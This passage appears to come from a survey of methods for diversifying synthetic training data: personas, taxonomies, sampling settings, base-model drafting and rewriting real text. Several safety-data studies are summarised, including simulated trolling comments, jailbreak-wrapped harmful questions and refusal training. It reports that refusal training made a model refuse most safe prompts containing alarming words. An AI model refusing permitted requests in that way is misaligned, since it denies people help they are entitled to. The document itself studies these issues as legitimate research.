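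### Personas for harmful comments

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, found larger gains when they simulated harmful comments on Reddit threads. They wanted to test the classifiers that detect such comments, but safety training also needs varied examples. Each persona combined a background, including a biography and favorite forums, with a description and examples of a strategy for causing trouble. They used six trolling strategies and, in a separate setting, four categories of abuse. They generated 3,000 comments with each of three models and compared them with comments generated from the thread alone.

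In the trolling setting, personas reduced overlap in wording and spread the comments more evenly over types of harm for all three models. Vocabulary grew from 4,044 to 6,776 words for Llama-3.1-70B and from 4,707 to 6,902 for GPT-4o. The type-token ratio (distinct words divided by total words) rose for Llama and a DeepSeek model but fell for GPT-4o. Dividing vocabulary by this ratio suggests that GPT-4o wrote about 70% more text with personas, and Llama nearly 30% more. Some of the extra vocabulary therefore probably comes from length, which the comparison did not hold constant. But longer text usually lowers the ratio, and Llama's rose, so length can't fully explain its larger vocabulary.

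The personas in the two studies gave the generators different kinds of guidance. A PR manager's job has little bearing on most creative-writing prompts, whereas a trolling strategy with examples tells the model how to respond. Assigning six such strategies at random almost guarantees a wider spread of harm types, so the strategies work much like a short list of categories. Lee and colleagues also tested backgrounds and strategies separately. Each visibly widened the spread of comments in a two-dimensional plot, but the plot doesn't show how much each contributed to the measured gain.

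The baselines also differed. Kambhatla and colleagues started from varied prompts that any model would answer. Lee and colleagues repeatedly asked for a harmful comment, which makes it easier for a model to keep using the same approach, and their generators sometimes refused. In the abuse setting, GPT-4o without personas used only 152 distinct words, so the increase to 2,152 with personas partly reflects fewer refusals.

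Even so, the simulation produced comments that existing tools miss. Four classifiers caught an average of 13.5% of the generated trolling comments, compared with 24.2% and 28.7% in two existing datasets of trolling. In a separate check of 100 comments, human judges distinguished harmful from harmless ones with 88.8% accuracy, so mislabeled harmless comments probably don't fully explain the low detection rate.

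### Optimizing the whole population

Adding personas one at a time doesn't guarantee a varied group. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) instead optimizes the code that creates the group. The goal is to cover the full range of possible attitudes, including rare ones, because unusual users can cause failures that a typical user would never reveal.

The program takes a context, such as customers of food delivery apps in London, and two or three dimensions along which people might differ. A language model first assigns each person a rough position on those dimensions, then expands each outline into a full persona. Every persona answers a questionnaire on five-point scales. The average of its answers for each dimension gives its coordinates, so the group forms a cloud of points in space.

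The team scores the cloud on six metrics:

- coverage of the space, estimated with random sample points
- volume of the smallest convex shape that contains all the personas
- distance between the two closest personas
- average distance between personas
- size of the largest empty region
- KL divergence from an even spread

AlphaEvolve improves the code over 500 rounds, using a language model to rewrite programs and keeping the versions that score well. The team used 30 questionnaires for training, ten for validation and ten for the final test, and generated 25 personas for each questionnaire.

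The best evolved program scored 0.82 for coverage on the test questionnaires, compared with 0.73 for Nemotron's personas and 0.65 for a program that Claude Opus 4.6 had rewritten for diversity. The evolved program led on all five metrics in the main comparison, although Claude's version came closer to an even spread on the training questionnaires. The test contexts were new, but the same model wrote both the training and test contexts from the same four example questionnaires, so this is a fairly easy test of generalization.

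Paglieri and colleagues also compared 100 personas with 1,000 real answers to a Big Five personality test. The evolved personas covered 62.9% of the human distribution, compared with 51.5% for Nemotron's, and 98% of the evolved personas fell within the range of the real answers. The human data came from an online test, so it may not represent the US population that Nemotron tries to match.

Questionnaire answers are only a proxy for what a persona will write in a conversation. In a small test with a simulated car crash, personas from the other methods stayed polite even after a distracted driver badly damaged their car, whereas some of the evolved ones got angry. That matters for alignment data because an assistant trained only with patient users gets little practice with angry ones. The team treats this evidence as mostly qualitative because measures of diversity in open-ended text are noisy.

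### Stereotyped and unrepresentative personas

A collection can include every demographic group and still portray each one narrowly. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 1,512 personas from three models with self-descriptions by 126 people in the United States. The people and the models answered the same six questions, about topics such as their values and an average day.

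The models' personas for minority groups often used words such as "heritage", "resilience" and "abuela". Human participants in every group wrote more about work, family and what they liked. The generated text scored lower on diversity and was more positive, with an average sentiment score of 0.81 for Hispanic personas and 0.48 for Hispanic participants. Adding age, occupation and relationship status to the prompt did not remove the focus on race.

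The comparison is uneven because every prompt told the model the persona's race, while the participants answered questions about themselves. But the prompts for White personas also named a race, and those personas used fewer racially marked words. A pipeline could therefore meet a quota for Hispanic users and still generate hundreds of very similar personas.

Census data can correct the proportions of age, sex and income, but it doesn't record most of what makes people act differently. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) notes that large real-world datasets each hold only fragments of a person, so it is impossible to reconstruct realistic, complete profiles from them. In *MetaPersona*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap with findings from 11,638 studies of human subjects. For a given question, their system retrieves relevant studies, picks the traits that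 best connect demographics to the outcome, and assigns each persona values for those traits. For belief in misinformation, one such trait is the tendency to reflect before answering.

Ye and colleagues matched each persona to a real survey respondent and compared their answers. With all three models tested, the method predicted people's ability to recognize false headlines better than three alternatives. On developers' attitudes to AI tools, GPT-5.2's agreement with the real answers rose from 0.07 under the best alternative to 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Results on income redistribution were mixed, and with GPT-5.2 the method didn't lead on any measure. They describe the work as still in progress.

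One of the alternatives gave each persona a written life story. On the main test, this raised GPT-5.2's typical prediction error to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 using demographics alone. The literature-based traits reduced the error to 0.27. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the life stories reduced the error, but the literature-based traits reduced it further.

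## Generating data from a taxonomy

A taxonomy lets the developer choose in advance which situations the dataset covers, whereas a persona changes who is asking but leaves the situations to the generator. The developer picks the factors that should vary, such as the type of harm or the format, and expands each into a tree of increasingly specific categories. A program then draws a leaf, or a combination of leaves from different trees, and puts it into the generator's prompt. A model or a person checks that the output fits the assigned categories.

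The developer can track coverage by finding which leaves of the taxonomy have no accepted items and generating more for them. Each item has to be checked against its leaf before it is accepted, because generators don't always follow the plan. If the plan specifies a request with unclear motives and the generator writes an openly malicious one, a pipeline without this check will still count the leaf as covered.

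### A grid of 60 cells

Suppose a developer can generate up to 6,000 safety-training prompts and wants them to vary by harm type (fraud, harassment, privacy violations or self-harm), user intent (harmless, unclear or harmful) and format (a direct question, a text to edit, a story, a translation or a chat log to summarize). This taxonomy has 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 cells, one for each combination.

Uniform sampling puts 100 prompts in every cell, while usage-weighted sampling follows the mix of real requests. Suppose the shares of real requests, in the order listed, are 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% for the harm types; 80%, 15% and 5% for the intents; and 60%, 20%, 10%, 8% and 2% for the formats. If the factors are independent, a cell's share is the product of the shares for its harm type, intent and format.

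| Cell | Uniform | Usage-weighted | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, harmless, direct question | 100 | 1,440 | 770 |
| Privacy, unclear, text to edit | 100 | 27 | 64 |
| Self-harm, harmful, chat log | 100 | 0.3 | 50 |

With usage weights, 21 of the 60 cells would get fewer than ten prompts on average, and the rarest cell has a 74% chance of getting none. Uniform sampling fixes this but raises the share of harmful requests from 5% to 33%, which could teach the student model to refuse too often. Splitting the budget between the two methods guarantees every cell at least 50 prompts and keeps some of the balance found in real usage. The weights may also be wrong, since real factors are rarely independent. For example, harmful requests might be framed as stories more often than harmless ones are.

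Each new factor multiplies the number of cells. Adding six languages gives 360 cells, four conversation lengths bring that to 1,440, and ten kinds of user bring it to 14,400. The 6,000 prompts can then cover at most 42% of the cells, and 100 prompts per cell would require 1.44 million prompts.

A less demanding goal is to include every pair of values at least once. In the original grid, 20 prompts are enough: one for each combination of harm type and format, with the intents rotated so that each appears with every harm type and every format. But 20 prompts leave out 40 of the 60 cells, so they can miss a failure that occurs only when three particular values are combined.

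Developers use similar grids for agents. For example, *AgentDoG* (2026) describes sampling one category each for the risk's source, the way the agent fails and the consequence.

### Curated examples at the leaves

Self-Instruct puts randomly chosen seed tasks into each prompt. Sudalairaj, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2024) argue in *LAB* that such a mixture resembles an average of the whole pool, so the generator reverts to the kinds of task it already tends to produce. Their method instead builds each prompt from the examples at a single leaf of the taxonomy.

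The LAB tree has three main branches. The knowledge branch divides first by type of document, such as textbooks and manuals, and then by field. The foundational branch covers mathematics, coding, language and reasoning, and takes its data from public datasets. The third branch is for tasks that combine knowledge with skills, such as writing a company-wide email about last quarter's results. Adding a task means creating a leaf and writing one to three examples for it.

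For the skills leaves, the open model Mixtral writes new questions and then removes any that are off-topic, potentially harmful or impossible for a language model to answer. It answers the rest and grades each question-answer pair from 1 to 3. For the knowledge leaves, the pipeline also gives Mixtral source documents and checks that its answers agree with them, so the data can cover subjects Mixtral has learned little about.

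Sudalairaj and colleagues generated 1.2 million samples with Mixtral and used them to train two models. The one based on Mistral 7B scored 7.66 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, compared with 7.34 for the best earlier model built on the same base. That earlier model had learned from data generated by GPT-4, a much stronger model than Mixtral. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the taxonomy was responsible. The LAB models were also trained in several phases, and the team didn't train a comparison model on data from randomly mixed seeds. The team also used MT-Bench to choose the best version of the model during skills training, which favors its models on that test.

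### From disciplines to homework questions

*Synthetic Data (Almost) from Scratch* (Li, Dong et al., 2024) describes GLAN, a Microsoft method that needs no example tasks and is modeled on the education system. GPT-4 proposed fields of knowledge and work, and human annotators voted on which to keep, leaving 126 disciplines. The team then asked GPT-4 ten times per discipline to list the subjects a student should learn, which gave 100 to 200 subjects for each. For each subject, GPT-4 wrote a syllabus of 10 to 30 class sessions with about five key concepts per session.

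To write a homework question, GLAN's generator receives the syllabus, one or two sessions and up to five of their concepts. A session with five concepts allows 31 selections. Two such sessions allow 575 more that draw on both, so a 20-session syllabus allows about 110,000. With 150 subjects in each discipline, there are roughly two billion possible selections across all disciplines. GLAN generated 10 million questions, which can cover at most about 0.5% of these selections. That is still around 500 questions per subject, enough to use each of the subject's hundred or so concepts several times.

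Training Mistral 7B on this data raised its score on GSM8K from 43.4 to 80.8 and on the harder MATH problems from 10.0 to 32.7. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, its score rose from 52.0 to 60.1 in science and technology but fell from 56.5 to 54.9 in the humanities and from 73.3 to 71.8 in the social sciences.

GLAN's taxonomy covers many humanities disciplines. About 20 of the 126 disciplines in GLAN's own test set are in the humanities and about four are formal sciences such as mathematics, with 50 questions from each discipline. But GLAN's lead over Mistral's official chat model was 2.48 points out of 10 in the formal sciences and 0.25 in the humanities. Li and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step answers in the training data help with calculation but add errors to questions that mostly require recall. Mathematics also recurs in many disciplines, such as calculus in physics.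 A taxonomy can thus cover a topic in detail while the model improves little on it, because the style of the training responses doesn't suit the topic's questions.

### Several trees at once

Davidson and colleagues' system, Simula, builds a separate tree for each factor, whereas LAB and GLAN each use one large tree. For a dataset of cat stories, the factors might be the type of cat, the story format and the intended audience.

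A model expands the trees one level at a time. For each node, it proposes a list of children several times, and the system pools the proposals. A second call then critiques the pooled list and adds, removes, merges or edits entries. Before the next level, the model can also write a plan for how specific the new entries should be, so that one branch doesn't list breeds while another lists individual animals.

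Sampling strategies set which trees are combined and with what weights, which stops the system from pairing mature themes with an audience of toddlers. Once the system has drawn a set of nodes, such as "house cat", "poem" and "travel enthusiast", the model turns it into a concrete instruction, perhaps for a haiku about a house cat's adventure. Repeating this step many times for the same nodes would cause mode collapse within that combination, so the model writes several instructions at once and the system picks among them. The system also makes a chosen fraction of the instructions more complex. A critic then checks the finished item against every requirement.

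More detailed trees give finer control, but each expansion can omit categories. Davidson and colleagues give the example of a tree that omits big wild cats, so no lion or tiger can appear in the data. If each expansion produces 90% of the children it should, a tree three levels deep contains only 0.9³, or 73%, of the right leaves. Coverage also multiplies across trees, so if three factors each have a tree with 78% of the right leaves, the system can reach only 47% of the right combinations.

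### What Simula's training runs found

Davidson and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate up to 512,000 items for each of five tests, then trained the small model Gemma 3 4B on them. They ran each setting ten times. The baseline drew categories only from the top level of each tree. A "global" version used all levels, a "local" version used only the top level but with varied and more complex instructions, and the full system combined both with the critic.

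| Test | Main difference between versions | Items the critic rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on cyber threats (CTI-MCQ) | Local alone leveled off before versions that used the full trees | 2% |
| Identifying the weakness behind a software vulnerability (CTI-RCM) | Local alone was much weaker with 4,000 or 16,000 items | 9% |
| Law-exam questions (LEXam) | Global alone did not beat the baseline | 61% |
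| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | Global alone improved slightly more slowly than the baseline | 9% |
| Mathematics, physics and computing in several languages (Global MMLU) | The critic gave a significant gain | 3% |

The full system was almost always the best version. On CTI-RCM, the student's accuracy rose from 40% to about 65%, close to the generator's 70%, and stopped improving at around 128,000 items. On GSM8K, it reached 75% and was still improving, with the generator at 88%. Leaf coverage is not always sufficient, since on two of the five tests the global variety from deeper trees helped only when combined with variety inside each cell.

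When the team repeated the CTI-MCQ experiment with a Qwen model as the generator, the full system again did best. But even the baseline used the top of the taxonomy, so these experiments compare deep trees with shallow ones and don't measure how much a taxonomy adds over having none. The full system also needs up to five times as many model calls per item. All five tests use questions with correct answers, so the gains may not carry over to training on refusals or judgment.

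### Building categories from existing data

A developer can also derive the categories from existing data. In *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected about 7 million existing instructions and had a language model tag each one with the knowledge and skills it requires. They merged tags with similar embeddings and dropped those that appeared fewer than 100 times, which left 21,378 tags. GPT-4 then grouped the most common tags into broad domains.

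The tags show which kinds of instruction are rare in the pool. The team kept every instruction with a tag that appeared fewer than 200 times, and 30% of those with tags that appeared 200 to 500 times. It also kept instructions that needed more than four skills or were hard for a base model. This left about 1.2 million seed instructions, which a stronger model rewrote into more demanding tasks.

The next stage is to find what the trained model still gets wrong. The model answers a set of test questions, and a stronger model compares its answers with reference answers and identifies the missing skill or knowledge. The stronger model then writes new questions to address that gap. Unlike counting empty leaves, this method targets the model's actual failures, but it finds only those that the test questions reveal.

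The final dataset, Infinity Instruct Subject, has about 1.5 million instructions. Llama 3 8B trained on it scored 35.3 on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests. Meta's own chat version of the model scored 20.6, and a model trained on GenQA, a generated dataset more than four times as large, scored 3.0. Dataset size doesn't explain the difference, but the quality of the responses might.

In a smaller experiment, Du and colleagues controlled for size by training the model on subsets of 20,000 instructions each. Scores rose with both coverage and difficulty, and seemed more sensitive to coverage. They measured coverage by how much of a two-dimensional map of embeddings a subset occupied, so the result is stronger evidence for using broader data in general than for using their tags.

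### Harmful requests and their harmless neighbors

A safety taxonomy needs a second dimension besides the type of harm, because two requests on the same topic can call for opposite responses. Some developers divide requests by severity, as in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025). Others add harmless requests that look dangerous, because a model trained only on harmful requests may learn to refuse any request with an alarming word.

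Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones have to be hard enough to teach a model something. *The Safety Operator* (2026) describes 200 generated pairs of harmful and harmless requests across ten categories. The harmless request in each pair shares sensitive keywords with the harmful one. It avoids openly protective wording, such as asking for an explanation of security measures, because models easily recognize such requests as harmless and almost never refuse them. The pairs are unevenly distributed, with 23% on fraud and deception and only 3%, or six pairs, on self-harm.

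*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) gives its generator a more precise rule for borderline requests. Either the intent or the action should be harmless, and the other should be harmful or ambiguous. For example, a novelist might ask how a con artist wins a victim's trust, where the intent is harmless but the action is not.

Datasets for classifiers that screen text are organized in similar ways. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), GPT-4 generated 33,100 samples across 51 subcategories. It also wrote 3,000 dangerous documents that look safe, 2,500 safe ones that look dangerous, and 900 boundary cases, including documents that belong to several categories. *Shieldstral* (2026) makes neighboring harm categories easier to distinguish by having a model rewrite safe text to fit one category but not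 a specified sibling category.

Some categories in a taxonomy are harder to fill than others. *OVERT* (2025), a test of whether image generators refuse harmless prompts, adapts existing prompts for seven risk categories. The existing prompts for two others, violence and discrimination, were too poor to adapt, so a model wrote new ones from scratch.

*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on how the two sides interact. The researchers wanted a model to refuse political manipulation but still answer other political questions. Their generator worked down from topic to subtopic to a specific intent, then wrote a request in the voice of a persona, with separate controls for length and style.

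For the responses, they instructed Qwen3-8B, the model they planned to train, to refuse each harmful request, and used a classifier called WildGuard to check whether it had. Qwen complied with or mishandled 8,009 of roughly 40,300 prompts (19.88%). A standard pipeline would have dropped these prompts, which can leave gaps in the dataset even when the original prompts cover every leaf of the taxonomy. They may also be the hardest cases and therefore the most useful for training. Retrying with progressively stronger instructions reduced the number of failures to 79.

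Training on the completed refusals raised the refusal rate for harmful political requests from 9.47% to 84.75% and reduced unsafe responses on three broader tests from 26.26% to 0.14%. But it also raised the refusal rate for the safe prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words, from 2% to 74%, a side effect that the safety scores did not measure.

The team also expanded the training data with pairs of requests that share a topic but differ in intent. On a held-out set, this reduced wrongful refusals of harmless requests from 32.94% to 4.16%, but it also reduced correct refusals of harmful requests from 91.88% to 87.72%. In another comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues kept the source of the harmless prompts the same but replaced answers taken from an existing dataset with Qwen's own verified answers. Wrongful refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, which suggests that the source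 of the responses matters as well as which requests the data covers.

These results come from one topic and mainly one model, and the team notes that its training sets were not perfectly matched. WildGuard both filtered the training data and scored the refusals, so the student model may partly have learned to satisfy that classifier. The held-out pairs came from an earlier pool of prompts, but the same procedure produced them, so they may be easier than requests from real users.

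### Blind spots in a model-written taxonomy

The main objection to this approach is that a model-written taxonomy has the same blind spots as the model. Davidson and colleagues measured the problem by comparing model-written taxonomies with six published by experts. The table shows the share of the experts' categories that the model produced with ordinary expansion and with repeated proposals and criticism.

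| Published taxonomy | Ordinary expansion | Proposals and criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Online harmful content | 59% | 75% |
| Risks of language models | 47% | 87% |
| Logical fallacies | 46% | 73% |
| Chemical elements | 78% | 99% |
| Minerals | 44% | 76% |
| Animal phyla and classes | 35% | 46% |

The method helped on every subject, but it still missed a quarter of the experts' categories of harmful content and more than half of the animal groups. The generated tree for harmful content also had many sensible categories that the experts' tree lacked, so human lists are incomplete too. However, a model from the same family as the generator judged which categories matched and which were sensible, and it may share the generator's biases. These subjects are also well documented, and a model could do worse on harms that few people have written about.

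Asking a model repeatedly for a list of categories recovers only those it sometimes produces. A category with a 5% chance of appearing in a single list has a 40% chance of appearing in at least one of ten independent lists. If the model never produces a category, a critic that uses the same model may overlook it for the same reason.

Human reviewers can add what the model missed, but review gets harder at lower levels of a taxonomy. In *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026), eleven researchers at Google reviewed the top two levels of the taxonomies, and agreement was at least 90%. They disagreed so much on the third level that reviewing it by hand for every new taxonomy was impractical, so the team instead fine-tuned a model on 2,576 expert-written examples. In a blinded review, that model's third-level categories were 88% accurate, compared with 60% for the original model's.

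Rashid and colleagues then searched for published sources that discuss each category and took details such as the country and the affected group from them. Test prompts from the full three-level tree produced more failures in four chatbots than prompts from the first two levels. The full-tree prompts are therefore useful for testing, but their higher failure rate could reflect harder prompts as well as wider coverage, and the study did not train a model on them. Published sources also can't cover harms that nobody has documented.

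Starting from existing instructions, as Du and colleagues did, makes the categories depend less on a model's list. But the categories then have the same gaps as the collected data, and dropping tags that appear fewer than 100 times deliberately removes some of the rarest skills. Categories could also come from features that researchers find in a model's internal activations, so that the model doesn't have to write a list.

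A developer can also test a finished taxonomy by sorting real requests into it. Simula includes a tool that does this by assigning each item to the most relevant node. This can hide gaps in the taxonomy, because a request that fits no node is still assigned to the nearest one. Adding a "none of these" option and having people read the requests assigned to it would reveal missing branches, but only if someone has already made a request that belongs in them.

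## Sampling and prompting methods that widen the output

Developers can also increase variety in the details that a persona or taxonomy leaves open by changing the token sampling method, the wording of the prompt, the model that writes the data, or the text it starts from. Most tests of these methods measure only how varied the output is. Fewer involve training a student model on the data, and some of those found no benefit from the extra variety.

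### Changing the token draw

A temperature of T replaces each token's probability p with p^(1/T), then rescales the results so they sum to 1. Suppose that at some point in a story the generator gives 90% to one good token, 1% to each of nine other good tokens, and 1% in total to 10,000 tokens that would lead to nonsense. At a temperature of 1.5, the nine alternatives double their combined share to 18%, but the nonsense tokens go from 1% to 43% because there are so many of them, even though each one is still very unlikely.

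*Turning Up the Heat* (2024) describes min-p sampling, which discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. The cutoff is therefore high when one token has most of the probability and low when the probability is spread over many tokens. With a fraction of 0.02, min-p would remove all the nonsense from the example and leave the nine alternatives with a combined share of 31%.

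This works only because the example ranks every good token above every bad one. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, tested whether real models rank tokens this way. They took a partly written story, tried next tokens down to rank 80,000, let the model finish each version, and had another model judge whether the result made sense. Good and bad tokens were mixed far down the ranking, so any cutoff either lost good tokens or let in bad ones. The problem got worse over the next two tokens, and larger models were only slightly better.

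Even when a model ranks every good token above every bad one, temperature sampling may not produce outputs that are both valid and diverse if the probabilities fall too steeply. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove this for an idealized case in which each token is less likely than the one ranked before it by a constant factor. As the permitted share of invalid outputs approaches zero, the effective number of outputs falls to at most 1/2^m of the number of valid ones, where m is the number of positions with more than one good token. With two good tokens at each of ten positions, there are 1,024 valid outputs, and the upper bound on the effective number falls to one.

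To estimate how much variety ordinary cutoffs lose, the team drew the first two tokens of each response only from tokens already judged valid. This gave an average embedding diversity of 0.40, compared with 0.29 for min-p at its best settings, 0.33 for a cutoff that keeps a fixed number of tokens, and 0.25 for sampling without a cutoff. Standard deviations were 0.11 to 0.15, so the ordering is less certain than the averages suggest.

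Both settings also act on one token at a time. Sampling a less likely adjective changes the wording of a sentence about a river, but the sentence is still about a river. To produce a new idea, the model has to sample an unlikely token at one of the few points that determine the subject, then continue coherently from it.

Changing sampling settings such as temperature adds no model calls, so it is worth trying, but its effect on the student model trained on the data is unpredictable. *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) generated training data with a small Llama model at several temperatures. On a task that involved predicting the output of code, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 reduced the average similarity of the examples from 0.450 to 0.365, but the student's accuracy fell from 22.9% to 20.1%. On short-answer questions based on Wikipedia, similarity barely changed and accuracy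 rose from 42% to 49%, though the test had only 100 questions.

### Changing the request

Attribute prompting uses a program, rather than the model, to supply the randomness. The developer writes lists of, say, 20 workplaces, 20 kinds of mistake and 20 reasons for hiding a mistake. The program randomly picks one item from each list and puts all three into the prompt, which allows 8,000 combinations. This needs almost no extra resources, but the lists can have gaps, as taxonomies can, and attributes, like personas, help only if they change the output.

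Another option is to show the generator its earlier outputs and ask for something different. This targets repetition, but the prompts keep growing. If a developer generates 1,000 examples of 200 tokens each and includes all the earlier ones in each prompt, the model reads about 100 million tokens to write 200,000. The requests also have to run one after another. Asking for several examples in a single response takes less compute, since the model can take account of the ones it has just written.

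Zhu, Asawa and colleagues compared these approaches using GPT-4o to write grade-school math problems. Lower similarity means more variety.

| Prompting method | Average embedding similarity |
|---|---|
| Separate, identical requests | 0.427 |
| Different randomly chosen examples in each prompt | 0.463 |
| Earlier problems shown, with a request for a different one | 0.398 |
| Several problems in one response | 0.347 |
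| A different persona in each prompt | 0.308 |

Personas scored best, but the team attributes this mostly to differences in the story around each problem rather than in the problem itself. Randomly changing the examples made the problems more alike. Asking for several emails at once reduced their similarity from 0.574 to 0.363, close to the 0.350 of a model without post-training, so the team's conclusion that prompting did not meaningfully diversify the emails seems too pessimistic. These methods had mixed effects on students.

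Verbalized sampling prompts a model for several responses and the probability of each, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. A program then either keeps every joke or draws one according to the stated probabilities. Zhang and colleagues proposed the method to counter the mode collapse that they trace to typicality bias. A request for one joke is most likely to produce the most typical joke, but a request for a distribution should produce a list with a wider range of jokes. The model generates the stated probabilities as text, so they may not match the probabilities it would assign to the jokes.

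Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did, without reducing factual accuracy or safety. They also report gains from using it to generate synthetic data. The method needs no training or access to the model's internals, and it takes fewer calls because each one returns several items. The reduction in calls is smaller for long conversations, because five of them may not fit comfortably in one response.

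It's less clear how much the probabilities contribute. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers to a question. With up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.4% of the known answers with a small Llama model and 92.8% with GPT-4o. The original verbalized sampling prompt covered 89.3% and 77.6%. These were simple questions with listable answers, so the result may not carry over to stories or test scenarios. But it suggests that verbalized sampling should be compared with a request for many items at once, and that direct prompting for a single item is too weak a baseline.

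Magpie generates user messages without asking the model for them. A chat model receives each conversation in a fixed template, with a marker that opens the user's turn, the user's message, and markers that open the assistant's turn. The developer gives the model only the part before the user's message. The model predicts what comes next, so it writes a plausible user message, such as a question about what material to use to build a nest. The developer then adds the markers for the assistant's turn, and the same model writes the response.

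Prompting a model with an empty template needs no seeds and only two generation steps per example, but the developer must control the raw template, which many commercial services don't allow. The variety comes from what the model has learned about the messages that usually fill the template. This may produce a broad range of ordinary requests, but the developer can't ask for a rare one. *Magpie* (2024) reports that its data worked better for SFT than earlier public datasets. With generated preference data added, the resulting Llama 3 models scored higher than a version of GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses. These results are evidence that the data is useful for training, but the quality of the responses may explain them as well as the variety of the requests.

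### Choosing a different generator

Post-training narrows a model's output, so a developer can use a base model, which has had only pretraining, to write the first draft. Base models follow instructions poorly and make more mistakes, so BARE (short for Base-Refine) gives the base model three examples to continue, then has an instruction-tuned model revise each draft. The second model is instructed to fix errors and ambiguities while keeping the theme.

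Zhu, Asawa and colleagues tested the drafting step by generating 500 messages in the style of 20 internet newsgroups, letting the model choose the group each time. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B covered 19 groups, missing one about religion. The instruct version covered 14, even though it ran at a higher temperature.

The BARE paper also tested quality by mixing one generated item with three real ones and asking a strong model to pick the worst. If the generated item is as good as the real ones, the judge should fail to pick it about 75% of the time. For math problems, the judge missed 44% of the base model's items, 51% of the instruct model's and 54% of BARE's. Refinement did not reduce variety, as the average similarity of the math problems was 0.313 before refinement and 0.305 after.

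The next table shows how students performed after training on data from the 70-billion-parameter models. The newsgroup student was a small text classifier trained on 500 items, and the others were Llama models trained on 1,000.

| Test | Before training | Instruct data | Base data | BARE data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the newsgroup | – | 30% | 29% | 49% |
| Grade-school math | 21.8% | 17.8% | 22.4% | 29.8% |
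| Short answers from Wikipedia | 33% | 55% | 53% | 54% |
| Medical research questions | 53% | 73% | 73% | 79% |
| Predicting code output | 18.6% | 26.0% | 24.4% | 25.6% |

On the newsgroup test, the base model's wider coverage brought no gain until the second model cleaned up the drafts. With the smaller, 8-billion-parameter generators, though, raw base data beat instruct data by 41% to 26%. BARE made little difference on two of the other tests. For code, the base model's drafts were less varied than the instruct model's because the base model copied phrases from the examples.

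The paper's headline result is a 101% improvement in math accuracy, from 17.8% with unrefined Llama instruct problems to 35.8% with base drafts that GPT-4o refined. When GPT-4o refined the instruct problems as well, accuracy reached 30.8%, so the base drafts account for 5 points of the 18-point gain, or 25 of the 500 test questions. With Llama as the refiner, the base drafts added 4.4 points.

BARE requires access to a base model and two calls per item. None of its tests involved refusals or judgment, where the refining model might replace more of the draft with its own typical output. Correcting the arithmetic in a word problem can leave the story unchanged, but improving a conversation about a moral dilemma may involve rewriting most of it.

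Developers can also mix several post-trained generators. This should help because Davey and colleagues found that responses from two different models are less alike than two samples from one model. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) tested how mixing generators affects the models trained on their output. They kept the roughly 15,000 questions in Dolly but replaced the human answers with new ones from either one Llama model or four models from different developers. They repeated this with small, medium and large generators, then fine-tuned Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on the results.

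The single-source data made the students' output more predictable. Schaffelder and Gatt measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. They computed it with the Llama model that had not been fine-tuned.

| Data used to train the 8B student | Perplexity of its output |
|---|---|
| No further training | 1.30 |
| Answers from one small model | 1.26 |
| Answers from four small models | 1.38 |
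| Human answers | 2.68 |

Students trained on several sources also predicted human text better than those trained on one, and their vocabulary remained more varied. Variety in meaning changed much less. Using four generators brought the students' output only slightly closer to that of the student trained on human answers.

The safety results were mixed. Schaffelder and Gatt gave the students harmful questions wrapped in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and counted responses that were both harmful and well written. Among the 8B models, 39.4% of responses met both criteria. The student trained on one small model's answers produced 36.3% of these, compared with the 25% expected if the four models tested had produced equal shares. But for the 70B student, mixing sources became riskier as the generators got larger. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that the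 generators' different approaches to safety may send the student conflicting signals, though they did not test this.

Mixing generators doesn't require more responses, but the developer has to run several models and reconcile their styles and refusal policies. In the experiment, the single source always belonged to the student's own Llama family, so some of the difference may come from learning from other families' answers rather than from diversity. A Llama model graded the harmfulness and quality of the responses, and no human raters checked its grades.

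### Starting from real text

Rewriting real examples gives a dataset variety that the generator might not produce by itself. *Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to remove private or toxic content from each example while changing as little else as possible. Developers can then use conversations they would otherwise have to discard.

To test diversity, the team had Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for abuse, and invent 100,000 short conversations. In samples of 10,000, the average overlap in two-word sequences was 0.0037 for the real messages, 0.0038 for the rewritten ones and 0.012 for the invented ones. The rewritten messages were also further apart by embedding distance than the invented ones (1.1 compared with 0.99). Rewriting lowered the average toxicity score from 0.19 to 0.13, slightly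 below the invented conversations' 0.14.

This is good evidence that rewriting can preserve variety in both wording and subject. But the alternative was fairly weak, since a pipeline with personas or a taxonomy would probably have generated more varied conversations. Real data also has gaps, so rewriting posts from a politics board won't produce many requests for help with a spreadsheet.

The evidence about student models is more limited. A small Gemini model trained on the rewritten messages answered 92% of a quiz about facts in the original posts. Its replies also sounded more human. Another model failed to identify them as machine-written 31% of the time, up from 4.2% before training. But Jiang, Araújo and colleagues did not train a student model on the invented conversations, so these results don't show that the extra variety helped.

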